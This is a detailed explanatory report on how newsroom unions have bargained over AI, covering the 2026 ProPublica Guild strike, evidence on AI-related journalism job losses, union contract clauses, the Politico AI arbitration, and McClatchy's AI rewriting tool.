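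This made little practical difference for a one-day strike, since ProPublica could hardly have recruited permanent replacements for investigative reporters in 24 hours, but it would have mattered more in a longer one. Using the four strike days that remained after April 8 one at a time would have carried a separate risk, because the NLRB does not protect repeated short strikes that form part of a single plan, a rule it applied against Walmart workers in 2019. Management could have argued that the later walkouts had no legal protection.

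## Is AI costing journalists their jobs?

The ProPublica Guild asked for a ban on AI layoffs before anyone at ProPublica had lost a job to AI. Some journalists elsewhere probably have, but by December 2026 there was little evidence that employers had replaced many of them with software. Most of the big cuts of 2025 and 2026 had other plausible causes, above all lost readers and revenue. The strongest case for a link to AI is the newspaper chain McClatchy, which laid off more than 90 union members in September 2026. Two months later, its executives told the remaining staff that they planned to rebuild the company around AI.

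### What managers and union officials reported

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries for its annual forecast. Two-thirds (67%) had not cut any jobs through AI so far, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall more than 40%*. The institute published the forecast in January 2026, so the answers describe newsrooms around the end of 2025.

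The institute invited senior people to respond instead of surveying a random sample. The survey also counted managers, not jobs, so a manager who had cut five jobs because of AI would count the same as one who had cut 500. Managers may also have underreported these cuts, since few would want to tell a researcher that they had replaced staff with software.

Union officials, by contrast, have an incentive to report jobs lost to AI, which makes their answers more persuasive. In April 2026, Gretel Kahn of the Reuters Institute interviewed four union representatives from the US, Greece and the Philippines, and none reported that AI had replaced a member. One of them, Ariel Wittenberg, chairs the union at Politico, where management had already broken the contract's AI terms. Members there had objected to how the company used AI but had not lost jobs to it.

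Four interviews are a small sample, though, and the two American unions already had contracts that addressed AI. The interviews also took place five months before the McClatchy layoffs.

### The Associated Press

The Associated Press (AP) offered buyouts to more than 120 US journalists on April 6, 2026, two days before the ProPublica strike. Julie Pace, its executive editor, said AP aimed to cut its global staff by less than 5% while moving from newspaper stories toward video and digital work (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation*). The union counted about 40 people who accepted (Cronin, 2026, *AP Enacts Layoffs on Top of Buyouts*). AP laid off 20 more in May. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) put the total reduction at 60.

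AP's revenue figures support its explanation. Large newspaper companies now supplied only 10% of its revenue. Its income from newspapers had fallen by 25% in four years, while its revenue from technology companies had tripled. Some of the technology revenue came from AI developers, including OpenAI, which licensed part of AP's text archive in 2023, and Google, which pays for news in its Gemini chatbot. Payments from AI developers were therefore helping to fund AP's journalism while it cut journalists' jobs.

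The union accused AP of getting rid of experienced staff and choosing to "flirt with artificial intelligence" instead of retraining them. It also said the company had ignored a request to bargain over AI. But the union did not claim in its statement that software would do the departing journalists' work.

AP's later cuts were more clearly due to offshoring. By September it had moved 19 US video production jobs to India, according to union figures in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026). In November it told the union that it would also eliminate eight US photo editing jobs and hire people in India to do the work. The union said this violated its contract and sought arbitration, according to *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India* (Katz, 2026). In a June memo, Pace had defended the Indian hub as a way to enlarge the production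 staff and improve speed and quality, but acknowledged that more layoffs were likely, according to *AP Defends Offshoring Production Jobs to India as More Layoffs Loom* (Ray, 2026).

For these AP photo and video editors, cheaper labor abroad was a more immediate threat than AI. The company would have had little reason to hire people in another country if software could have done the editing well enough.

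### McClatchy

McClatchy, which owns about 30 newspapers and has been owned by the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management since 2020, laid off more than 90 unionized staff at 17 publications on September 10, 2026. That was 40% of its unionized workers according to the NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026), but about 30% according to Noveck, who also cited the union. The two percentages imply memberships of roughly 225 and 300, and neither account explains the difference. Total job losses were higher because the union's count left out editors and the chain's nonunion papers.

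*Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. The Miami Herald's Spanish-language sister paper lost its entire writing staff. The Centre Daily Times lost three of its five news reporters only weeks after its journalists won AI protections in their first contract.

Greg Farmer, the executive in charge of local news, wrote in a staff memo that the company had maintained its investment in local reporters for five years and measured the results. He said it could not keep investing "where subscriber interest does not support the investment." The parts of the memo that Noveck quoted did not mention AI as a reason for the layoffs. An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI.

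The union accused McClatchy of replacing its members' work with AI, and had grounds for suspicion. That spring the company had introduced a tool that rewrites reporters' articles, which led to union grievances. One analysis cited by Mills Rodrigo also found that AI-generated content made up as much as 20% of the articles on two of the chain's sites. But when Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* examined the cuts a week later, it was still unclear how AI would figure in the company's plans.

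Executives made those plans much clearer at an online staff meeting on November 6. Keierleber (2026) obtained audio of the meeting for *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. The executives described an "AI-native operating model" that would automate core and non-core work. Chief operating officer Jeff Dorsey said one purpose was to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat." Paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors by 39%.

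That is hard to reconcile with McClatchy's statement to the Idaho NewsGuild after the layoffs that inability to pay wages had not caused them. The company may have had a legal reason for choosing those words. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Truitt* (1956), an employer that pleads inability to pay during bargaining generally has to show the union financial records to support the claim. A company that is losing readers and short of cash might therefore avoid making that claim to keep its records private.

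The jobs McClatchy cut also complicate the union's accusation. They included city hall reporters in Miami and Tacoma and the only two investigative reporters at The Charlotte Observer. A tool that summarizes existing articles cannot do that work, and with fewer reporters it will have fewer articles to summarize. In these cases, McClatchy seems to have stopped paying for this kind of journalism rather than found a cheaper way to produce it.

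Spending on AI could still have contributed to the cuts by leaving less money for salaries, even if the AI did none of the reporters' work. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at The Sacramento Bee, told CJR that McClatchy had made "huge investments" in AI products. The company may also replace the missing reporters' work with AI-written articles later.

### Employers that put AI in the announcement

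Some employers have linked job cuts and AI more openly. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, two weeks after hiring a newsroom AI lead, according to TheWrap's *Business Insider Lays Off 21% of Staff*. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, blamed unstable traffic, writing that 70% of the business was sensitive to it and that the company had to shrink to a size that could withstand "extreme traffic drops outside of our control."

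The same memo said Business Insider was "going all-in on AI." *Business Insider Cuts 21% of Staff as It Increasingly Embraces GenAI* quoted a joint statement in which the union and The NewsGuild of New York called this shocking. The union also pointed out that this was the company's third round of layoffs in three years, which suggests that the business had problems before its AI plans.

Business Insider's owner, the German publisher Axel Springer, bought Britain's Telegraph in June 2026. In October the Telegraph announced up to 100 job cuts as it sought to become an AI-powered business (Brooker, 2026, *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs as it targets being 'global, AI-powered'*). In an email to staff, the paper also promised faster decisions, a simpler organization and more revenue from events, puzzles and licensing, but did not say which jobs AI would take over.

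When USA Today Co. cut an undisclosed number of jobs in September 2026, a company spokesperson was even vaguer, listing "advances in technology" among the things it was adapting to.

Companies' explanations for layoffs are weak evidence of whether AI caused them, because companies have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role and to hide it. A new owner who has promised a transformation may prefer to present ordinary cost-cutting as an AI strategy. If union contracts restrict AI layoffs, a company has good reason to attribute them to something else.

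### Why the cause is hard to establish

Journalists can lose their jobs to AI even if their own employer never uses it. When a search engine answers a question with an AI summary, fewer people click through to the article, and the publisher loses advertising and potential subscribers. Google search sent 33% less traffic to news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's account of data from more than 2,500 sites. Media leaders it surveyed expected search traffic to fall a further 43% over three years.

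Those figures do not separate the effect of AI summaries from that of readers moving to video and social media. But lost traffic may well have eliminated more newsroom jobs than software that writes articles. The ProPublica Guild's proposed ban covered layoffs resulting from AI adoption, so it probably would not have protected anyone laid off because traffic fell. Lost traffic threatens ProPublica less directly than it does Business Insider, but ProPublica may eventually find it harder to attract donors if fewer people read it.

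Newspapers were also shrinking long before generative AI. Tobitt's employer, the trade publication Press Gazette, counted about 6,000 journalism job cuts in the UK and US in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025. If AI had been the main cause, the annual total would probably have risen as newsrooms adopted it. But the count is rough, and a fall in cuts from other causes could have hidden a rise in cuts due to AI. Early 2026 also brought some very large cuts, including a proposal to eliminate a third of jobs at The Washington Post.

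Neither layoff counts nor layoff bans cover buyouts or unfilled vacancies. Two-thirds of the AP journalists who left that spring took buyouts. Four of the 32 jobs the Miami Herald cut in September were vacancies it froze. AI's effects may well appear in hiring before they appear in layoffs.

### What studies of other workers found

Economists can avoid some of these problems by comparing many employers at once. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records for millions of US workers, supplied by ADP, the country's largest payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do and tracked employment from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to mid-2025.

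Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, after accounting for events that affected a whole company, such as a bad year for sales. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours across 11 occupations, including journalism. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and matched their answers to official employment records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, but the data ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

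Both findings can be true, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without changing the hours or pay of its current staff. The Danish study is more relevant to working journalists, while the American one suggests that a decline in jobs might start with beginners.

AI may affect freelancers sooner because clients can stop giving them work. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) examined the online marketplace Upwork after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers in writing-related work got about 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected fields, and earned about 5% less. Many of them wrote marketing copy or proofread documents, so the result applies better to routine editing than to reporting.

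None of these studies covers 2026, and AI systems have improved a great deal since the researchers collected their data, so the effects could be larger now. The American study did not examine newsrooms separately, but it suggests that at ProPublica, AI poses more risk to reporting fellows and junior business staff than to experienced investigative reporters. Seniority protection would do little for the fellows and junior staff.

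### What AI can do in a newsroom

By late 2026, AI systems could do some of a reporter's information gathering and much of the work that follows. Bauder reported in March that newsrooms were using AI to suggest headlines, summarize stories and search the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and that AI had largely ended the need to transcribe interviews by hand. The union representatives Kahn interviewed broadly accepted AI for transcription, translation and summaries of large datasets.

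AI also writes articles for publication. At The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, some reporters do interviews and collect quotations, then give them to software that writes the story. An editor checks the result. The paper's editor, Chris Quinn, defended this as the best use of limited resources. Nick Lichtenberg, one of the two reporters on the AP buyouts article, used AI to produce more than 600 stories at Fortune, according to Kahn. McClatchy has four new sites, on crime, college sports, the outdoors and the coastal South, that carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content. McClatchy also uses AI in legal review and finance, which matters for the ProPublica Guild because the union includes business staff.

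The Plain Dealer's arrangement could let each reporter cover more events or let the paper employ fewer reporters. The technology is the same in both cases, and the choice depends on the paper's budget and how many more stories its readers want.

AI mistakes have been common. Bloomberg corrected several AI-generated summaries, and the technology site Ars Technica published quotations that AI had invented. These errors date from 2025 and early 2026, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems fail. A newsroom still needs a person to check AI's work because even rare errors can be libelous.

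Journalism depends most on people for getting information that nobody has written down. A source who could lose their job for talking has to decide whether to trust the reporter, often over several meetings. A reporter also has to notice that a council member looked uncomfortable when a contract came up, or persuade a clerk to look for a missing file. Software could already ask a willing person a list of questions. If it couldn't, The Seattle Times's promise that AI would not interview sources would have meant little.

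### Schleuss and Mahadevan on the future of the work

Jon Schleuss, The NewsGuild's president, thinks people will always be better reporters than AI. He was still making a similar case in November 2026, when he urged publishers in a Fast Company interview to focus on "humans that are telling stories and holding power to account" (quoted in Tameez, 2026, *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*).

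Schleuss's claim is well supported for investigative reporting today, but "always" is much harder to defend, given how quickly AI has taken over writing tasks that recently seemed to need a person. Even if he is right, being better than AI may not save a journalist's job. McClatchy decided that too few subscribers were interested in its investigative reporters' work, and did not claim that software could do it better.

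Alex Mahadevan, the AI specialist at Poynter, expects some newsroom jobs to disappear and others to appear. So far there are few new jobs, though examples are easy to find. Business Insider hired one AI lead and then cut a fifth of its staff. The Miami Herald hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" in 2025 to oversee machine-written material, but by July 2026 that person was simply reporting on real estate, an employee told Mills Rodrigo. The new jobs also may not go to the people who lost the old ones, since a laid-off copy editor may lack the skills to build or supervise an AI system.

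Mahadevan also told Bauder that audiences do not want a newsroom "completely taken over by AI." That preference may protect ProPublica's reporters better than it protects their colleagues. Donors pay for investigations that other newsrooms do not do, and would probably notice if software replaced the reporters. They would be much less likely to notice if ProPublica used AI for work that other union members do, such as writing fundraising emails, sorting tips or maintaining the website.

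## What have other newsroom unions won on AI, and have the clauses held?

Unions at other newsrooms had already won much of what the ProPublica Guild went on strike for, including bans on layoffs caused by AI. Clauses on notice, human review and bylines have mostly held when unions enforced them, although the main test took well over a year. The layoff bans are harder to judge because no union appears to have taken one to an arbitrator.

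### How many contracts cover AI?

The NewsGuild's first AI clauses date from 2023. The number of its contracts that cover AI rose from 57 in early March 2026 to between 85 and 90 in July, according to figures its president, Jon Schleuss, gave Bauder and Axios.

That is a rise of about half in less than five months. If a typical contract lasts three years, the union would renew about 37 of its 283 contracts in those months, and at least three-quarters of those renewals would have had to add AI language for the first time. This is possible, since AI had become a common demand and new units were also signing first contracts. But Schleuss was giving an estimate and may have counted differently.

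The totals also count contracts with weak AI clauses the same as contracts that ban layoffs. Tech workers at The New York Times, for example, who had struck for eight days, won a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", according to NewsGuild. It has to meet twice a year if the union asks.

Contract announcements often give few details about AI "guardrails", a word that can mean anything from a labeling rule to a job guarantee. CJR reported that CBS and VTDigger, a nonprofit news site in Vermont, had ratified contracts with AI guardrails in the spring of 2026. Staff at The Philadelphia Inquirer later approved a three-year contract with "new guardrails", according to Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*.

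Some strong contracts may not cover AI. Forbes staff stopped work twice before winning their first contract in September 2026. The NewsGuild's published highlights include just cause, a one-year recall period and a firewall between the editorial and business sides, but nothing on AI. Unions usually advertise their AI terms, so the Forbes contract probably has no major ones.

### Bans on layoffs

Ziff Davis's 2024 contract was the first in the NewsGuild to prohibit both layoffs and base salary cuts due to generative AI, according to Nieman Lab, which reviewed the text. Without the ban on salary cuts, a company could keep an editor, give most of the editor's work to software and reduce the editor's pay to match.

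In return, the contract does not restrict which editorial tasks AI can do. Ziff Davis could use it to write headlines or draft whole articles, as long as human editors directed and reviewed the work. A ban on AI layoffs therefore doesn't have to "freeze editorial decisions", as ProPublica's managers feared, though it does limit how much money an employer can save through those decisions.

The Associated Press signed a three-year contract in December 2023 with what its union called "protections against the riskier aspects of AI". Gretel Kahn of the Reuters Institute lists it among agreements under which AI cannot displace staff. Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents AP staff, thought the language was good but wanted to discuss the many new uses of AI with the company. AP's 2026 job cuts did not clearly test the clause, because the union has not shown that AI took over the work.

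The ProPublica Guild cited two other nonprofits, CalMatters and Grist, as models. CalMatters has a ban on replacing employees with AI, but there is little public detail about what Grist agreed to.

The Texas Tribune is a closer match for ProPublica because it is a nonprofit with a wall-to-wall union, and its staff also spent two years negotiating a first contract. In that contract, according to The NewsGuild's *Texas Tribune Guild members secure raises, AI protections and guaranteed benefits* (2026), the Tribune promised not to lay off journalists "to replace their news-gathering and reporting work" with AI. Other employees get eight extra weeks of severance if the Tribune lays them off "solely for the purpose of implementing" AI.

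An accountant on the contract's minimum salary of $62,000 would receive about $9,500 extra. But the word "solely" makes this easy to avoid, since the company could cite a budget shortfall as a second reason. Some staff, such as copy editors, might also get neither protection. They are journalists, so they may not qualify for the severance, but an employer could argue that copy editing is not news-gathering or reporting. The union's summary doesn't settle this, though the full contract may.

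### Severance, notice and bargaining

Politico's contract, which the NewsGuild often holds up as a model on AI, appears to rely on notice, bargaining and money instead of a ban. When the two sides reached a deal in 2024, The NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract* described its layoff protections as "enhanced" for the adoption of AI. According to Kahn, the company must pay higher severance for AI-related layoffs. ProPublica's management thus had a precedent for offering severance instead of a ban, but Politico's union also won the right to bargain over new tools, which ProPublica's managers refused to grant. Other NewsGuild contracts combine severance with transfers to new roles and training for them.

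Clauses on notice and bargaining came before the bans. In August 2023, staff at FT Specialist, a group of trade titles owned by the Financial Times, ratified a contract that requires the company to discuss new technology with the union in advance. The union then has "the right to bargain expeditiously" over its effects.

Journalists at three small newspapers in Skagit County, Washington, won something similar in September 2026 after a three-day strike. Fletcher (2026) reported in *Skagit News Workers settle for deal* that their employer, Adams MultiMedia, has to notify the union of any change to its rules on AI and negotiate over the effects if the union asks. The company can still change the rules whenever it likes. Cameron Martinez, a reporter at the Skagit Valley Herald, called this a good compromise but "not like the real solid ruling" Martinez had hoped for.

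Federal law would probably have given the Skagit union a right to bargain over many of those effects anyway. But the clause also requires the company to announce a change rather than leave reporters to discover it, and if the company doesn't, the union can file a grievance instead of a charge with the NLRB.

### Human review, labels and bylines

A third group of clauses limits how a newsroom uses AI. The New Republic's contract allows union members to use generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not as the primary tool for creating that work. Ziff Davis must label AI-generated content, and the label for a video or podcast must be in the recording itself, not just the description.

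Ziff Davis also may not use AI to impersonate an employee without consent. Writers had reason to worry about this in July 2024, when the new owners of The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a defunct technology blog, published AI-generated articles under the names of its former writers.

MinnPost, a Minnesota nonprofit, agreed to follow guidelines on AI from the AP and the Society of Professional Journalists. The rules can therefore change without new bargaining, which partly answers the objection that AI clauses go out of date, but neither MinnPost nor its union controls them. The contract also requires a person to edit and fact-check all AI-generated content.

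The differences between these contracts matter most when an employer wants to cut a job. Suppose a newsroom introduces an AI editing tool and wants to lay off one of its three copy editors as a result. The table applies the contract terms, as unions and reporters have described them, to this case.

| Contract | Could it lay off the copy editor? | What else would it have to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis (2024) | No | Have human editors review AI-generated content, label it, and discuss the tool with a committee that includes union members |
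| The New Republic | No | Avoid using AI to fill a vacancy if a copy editor quits |
| Texas Tribune (2026) | Perhaps, if copy editing is not "reporting work" | Generally lay off newer staff first |
| Politico (2024) | Probably | Give 60 days' notice, bargain in good faith and pay higher severance |
| FT Specialist (2023) | Probably | Discuss the tool in advance and bargain over its effects |
| Skagit newspapers (2026) | Probably | Announce any change to the AI rules and bargain over its effects on request |
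| MinnPost (2024) | Probably | Have a person edit and fact-check AI-generated content |

### The Politico arbitration

The PEN Guild is the union for journalists at Politico and its energy and environment publication, E&E News. Its contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would materially affect members' job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

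The dispute concerned two products. Politico used the first, Live Summaries, to publish AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. The summaries appeared near the top of the homepage, without human editing and outside the newsroom's normal publishing system. The second, Capitol AI Report-Builder, generated reports of about 500 words on request for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's service for policy professionals. No editor reviewed these reports, which had headlines and cited the journalists' bylined articles.

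The union first filed grievances in August 2024, the month of the convention, but Politico still seems to have used Live Summaries at the debate that October. The case reached a hearing on July 11, 2025, as The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) announced, and the arbitrator ruled on November 26.

The arbitrator found that Politico had violated the contract with both products, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The company had not given notice, bargained or provided human oversight. Live Summaries contained factual errors, lacked context and broke Politico's style rules, and editors had not corrected them. Report-Builder had made "glaring errors" and misinterpreted its sources. The arbitrator wrote that AI was clearly faster, but that as Politico had used it, it "cannot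 yet rival the hallmarks of human output", meaning accuracy and reliability.

Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honor the contract. They also wrote in a statement that "we do not plan on being left behind". *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) includes the full statement.

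The two sides then negotiated a remedy for several months. In 2026, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and never to revive Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The notice clause alone would not have guaranteed this much, because Politico might have been able to launch both products lawfully if it had given 60 days' notice, bargained in good faith and had editors check the output.

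The ruling is good evidence that a union can enforce an AI clause. It also supports the ProPublica Guild's demand to put the company's AI principles in the contract. Politico's ethical standards were its own editorial policy, but because the contract referred to them, an arbitrator could decide whether Politico had followed them.

Enforcement was slow, however. A notice period is meant to let the union object before a product appears, but by the time of the ruling, the events that Live Summaries had covered were long over. Politico agreed to close Report-Builder even later.

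The union called the ruling an important precedent for the industry, but other arbitrators do not have to follow it. They interpret the contract in dispute, and many newsroom contracts have weaker wording. The findings about accuracy may also become less useful as AI improves, as the arbitrator implied with the word "yet", but the failure to give notice would have violated the contract even if the summaries had been perfect.

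The case also didn't test whether the contract protects jobs, since no member was known to have lost one to AI. In its releases, the union reported more than 270 members in December 2025 and more than 225 in 2026. The releases include no reason for the difference, but the earlier figure may have been out of date, because the union had been using it since 2024.

### McClatchy's content scaling agent

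The next large test involves McClatchy, whose September layoffs hit many of the newsrooms that had filed grievances about its AI tool that spring. The tool, the content scaling agent, uses Anthropic's Claude to turn a reporter's finished article into summaries, versions for particular audiences and scripts for short videos. Eric Nelson, a McClatchy vice president, promoted it to staff as "a powerful addition to our toolbox", according to TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory*.

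Reporters at The News Tribune in Tacoma found out about the company's experiments by accident. A colleague had written a feature about Buddy, a golden retriever who rode in a motorcycle sidecar. Some weeks later, Kristine Sherred, the paper's food reporter, found a rewritten version on the same website. It was "choppy and charmless" and no longer had the original reporter's byline, according to the Northwest Labor Press account quoted in Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) added that the original had made clear to local readers that Buddy lived in nearby Gig Harbor, while the new version suited a general internet audience.

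By the end of April 2026, unions at the Miami Herald, The Sacramento Bee, The Kansas City Star and the Idaho Statesman had filed grievances against McClatchy, as had the union for several of the company's papers in Washington State. CJR reported that they accused the company of violating clauses that require advance notice of major technological changes.

The unions' case may be harder than the one at Politico, where the contract had a clause written for AI. McClatchy could argue that software for summarizing articles is an ordinary editing aid, not a major change. But the tool produces a new kind of article for publication, often under the name of someone who did not write it, and an arbitrator could reasonably consider that a major change.

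Neither McClatchy nor the unions appear to have announced a ruling or settlement by early December 2026. If the grievances take as long as Politico's did, a decision will not come until summer 2027. Meanwhile, the company has laid off many of the reporters whose work the tool rewrites.

### Bylines at the Sacramento Bee

The dispute over bylines moved much faster. Sacramento Bee journalists had ratified a contract with AI provisions in February. On March 27, more than 30 of them told management they would withhold their names from stories the tool produced, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. The executive editor met union leaders on April 1 and confirmed that the paper would not add reporters' bylines to AI-generated stories, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

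McClatchy's practice elsewhere suggests that the union made a difference. The Centre Daily Times, which did not yet have a union, labeled the tool's articles "Reporting by" with the journalist's name and a note about AI assistance. At the Bee, the label named the editor instead. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said the company would use reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a union contract did not prohibit it. This is one of the clearest examples of a clause's effect because both papers had the same owner and used the same software.

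All seven journalists at the Centre Daily Times asked McClatchy to recognize their union soon after the company began putting their names on AI-written stories, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*.

The Bee's clause still allows the company to publish the stories. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter there who has interviewed many families of people killed in traffic, told CJR about now having to explain to them that the employer "might feed their story to a chatbot" and publish the result as a list of takeaways. That is a problem for the family even if Lange's name is left off the list.

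### How McClatchy negotiates AI wording

By January 2026, McClatchy had agreed in talks with its Pacific Northwest unions that generative AI "shall not be employed to perform newsgathering", such as interviewing sources or filing public records requests. The company refused to put an AI ethics policy in the contract, set rules for correcting AI's errors or promise not to publish deepfakes.

The unions had also proposed that McClatchy publish content "created by Generative AI" only with direction and editorial review by humans. This closely resembles the language Ziff Davis accepted in 2024. McClatchy crossed out the sentence and suggested adding "substantially" before "created". With that word, the company could argue that the rule did not cover the content scaling agent, because a reporter had created the substance of each article and the software had only rearranged it.

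Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Idaho Statesman, said union negotiators worried that a ban on deepfakes might also prevent the paper from showing a simulated flood or a reconstructed crime scene. They decided to target images and video that "a reasonable viewer might confuse" with the real thing.

Clark was also skeptical of the Miami Herald's terms, where the AI policy was "not necessarily terrible" but the company could change it at any time. But Sherred told NWPB (2026), a public broadcaster in Washington State, that the Herald's union had secured AI protections in its contract. Both could be right if the contract includes some protections but leaves the detailed rules to company policy.

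Each McClatchy union has to negotiate separately, even though executives choose the software for the whole chain. The company can therefore make concessions in Sacramento without changing anything in Idaho, which makes a strong contract at one paper less useful as a precedent for the others.

### The New York Times, The Seattle Times and Reuters

At an April 27 negotiating session, New York Times management rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, citing the need for flexibility. One proposal would have let reporters remove their bylines from articles if editors had used AI on them without the reporters' knowledge.

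Shortly before, the paper had published a book review that turned out to include material plagiarized with the help of AI, which gave the union a useful example. The union wrote to management that staff were told to use AI "ethically" but given "little guidance on what exactly that means". Management could answer that the paper's existing principles already covered the problem, but that argument against more specific contract rules is weaker when staff find the principles unclear.

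Kaste reported that the Seattle Times's union picketed at lunchtime on September 30 because management's promise about interviewing and writing did not cover every newsroom job.

The Texas Tribune and McClatchy made similar distinctions. All three employers promised that people would gather the news, but none is known to have given copy editors or production staff the same assurance. News-gathering is the work AI is least able to take over, so the promise restricts an employer little. A similar clause at ProPublica, where the Guild also represents fundraisers and software developers, would have protected the members least at risk from AI.

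Reuters journalists came closer to a strike. On November 16, 94% of those voting authorized one, with turnout of nearly 96%, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). That is about 270 yes votes in a unit of nearly 300. The journalists' contract had expired in December 2025, and their union had filed five unfair labor practice charges during the talks.

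AI was one of several issues at Reuters, along with pay, a merit system that the union considered arbitrary, and managers who did union members' work. Management had rejected the union's proposals for human oversight of AI-generated content and for a share of AI licensing profits. It had also refused what the union called "reasonable compensation" for people whose jobs AI might eliminate. ProPublica's managers had offered a similar payment, severance, in place of the layoff ban their union wanted.

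Reuters and its union announced a tentative three-year deal on December 7, with raises totaling 12% and "new guardrails on AI" (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract*). The announcement did not explain what the guardrails were or whether they included compensation for lost jobs. Members were due to vote on the deal the next day (Roush, 2026, *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal*). Scott DiSavino, who chairs the unit, credited the agreement partly to preparations for a strike.

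### Can a contract reach the technology companies?

Matt Pearce, a former Los Angeles Times reporter who once led the Media Guild of the West, argued in September 2026 that bargaining with one employer cannot constrain the technology companies putting pressure on newsrooms. The McClatchy unions can restrict how McClatchy uses Claude, but they have no agreement with Anthropic. A newspaper union also cannot negotiate with Google over how its search engine summarizes the news.

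Politico's managers described much the same pressure after they lost the arbitration. Sheikholeslami and Harris told staff that Google, Apple and Meta were shaping readers' habits and competing directly for their attention. The union could shut down two of Politico's AI products, but readers could still get summaries of its reporting elsewhere.

AI competitors also threaten small publishers. Culpepper noted that The Record North Shore, a nonprofit news site near Chicago, sued the company behind an AI competitor in November 2026, accusing it of systematically republishing the site's reporting and photographs. No AI clause at The Record would have covered a competitor's website.

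The NewsGuild responds that contracts are what workers can get now. Schleuss told Axios that the only meaningful guardrails on workplace AI were coming from "the bargaining table", and that "without a contract and without a union, you have no say". That fairly describes what happened with bylines at McClatchy. But it doesn't really answer Pearce's point about what technology companies do to employers, because it only concerns how employers use AI.

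Unions, including those at Reuters and the Times, have also tried to close that gap by demanding a share of the money that AI companies pay publishers for licenses. But journalists would get nothing from a company that used their articles without a license, and the publisher would still negotiate the price.

In March 2024, a coalition of national media unions also wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asking for laws to protect journalists from displacement by AI. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that rules negotiated by unions could easily become federal policy if Congress had the will. On this view, unions can use contracts to try out rules that a law could later extend to everyone. But Congress had made little progress by the summer of 2026, and a law modeled on newsroom contracts would regulate employers. Copyright or competition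 law would do more to restrain technology companies.

Bargaining with many publishers at once could help in the meantime. Italy's main journalists' union called two days of strikes in 2026 after publishers refused to accept basic rules on AI, according to Kahn. Common rules would at least stop publishers from competing by replacing staff. In the US, however, unions can generally bargain with a group of employers only if those employers agree, and the unions at McClatchy have not been able to negotiate together with even that one company.

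## What did the July 2026 contract give the union, and what did it leave out?

The four-year contract that ProPublica Guild members ratified on July 31, 2026 gave them raises of 13 to 24%, just-cause protections and seats on a new AI committee. It probably does not include a ban on AI layoffs, the demand that had drawn the most attention. The contract requires ProPublica to keep an AI policy, but it could follow that policy and still lay off someone whose work AI had taken over.

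### What the union announced

Neither side appears to have published the contract, and ProPublica does not seem to have commented on it publicly. The known terms come from The NewsGuild's ratification announcement, and CWA published a condensed version the following week. The NewsGuild called the ratification vote overwhelming but gave no count. It had used the same word in March for a 92% vote.

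The table compares the July terms with the four demands Nieman Lab listed in March and with more detailed requests the union and its negotiators had made public by the day of the walkout.

| What the union wanted | What it announced in July | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Just cause, with due process and representation | Won |
| Raises that keep up with the cost of living | 13–24% over four years | Partly won |
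| Smaller pay gaps for local reporters and business staff | Individual raises for about 15% of members | Partly won |
| AI disclosure and human involvement written into the contract | A required AI policy with commitments to both | Partly won |
| A say in how, why and when ProPublica adopts AI | An AI committee that includes union members | Partly won |
| A ban on AI layoffs | Nothing | Not in the published terms |
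| Seniority protection in layoffs | Nothing, though laid-off staff get 14 months of recall rights | Not in the published terms |
| A right to decline AI tools in good faith | Nothing | Not in the published terms |
| Continued bargaining over AI during the contract | Nothing | Not in the published terms |

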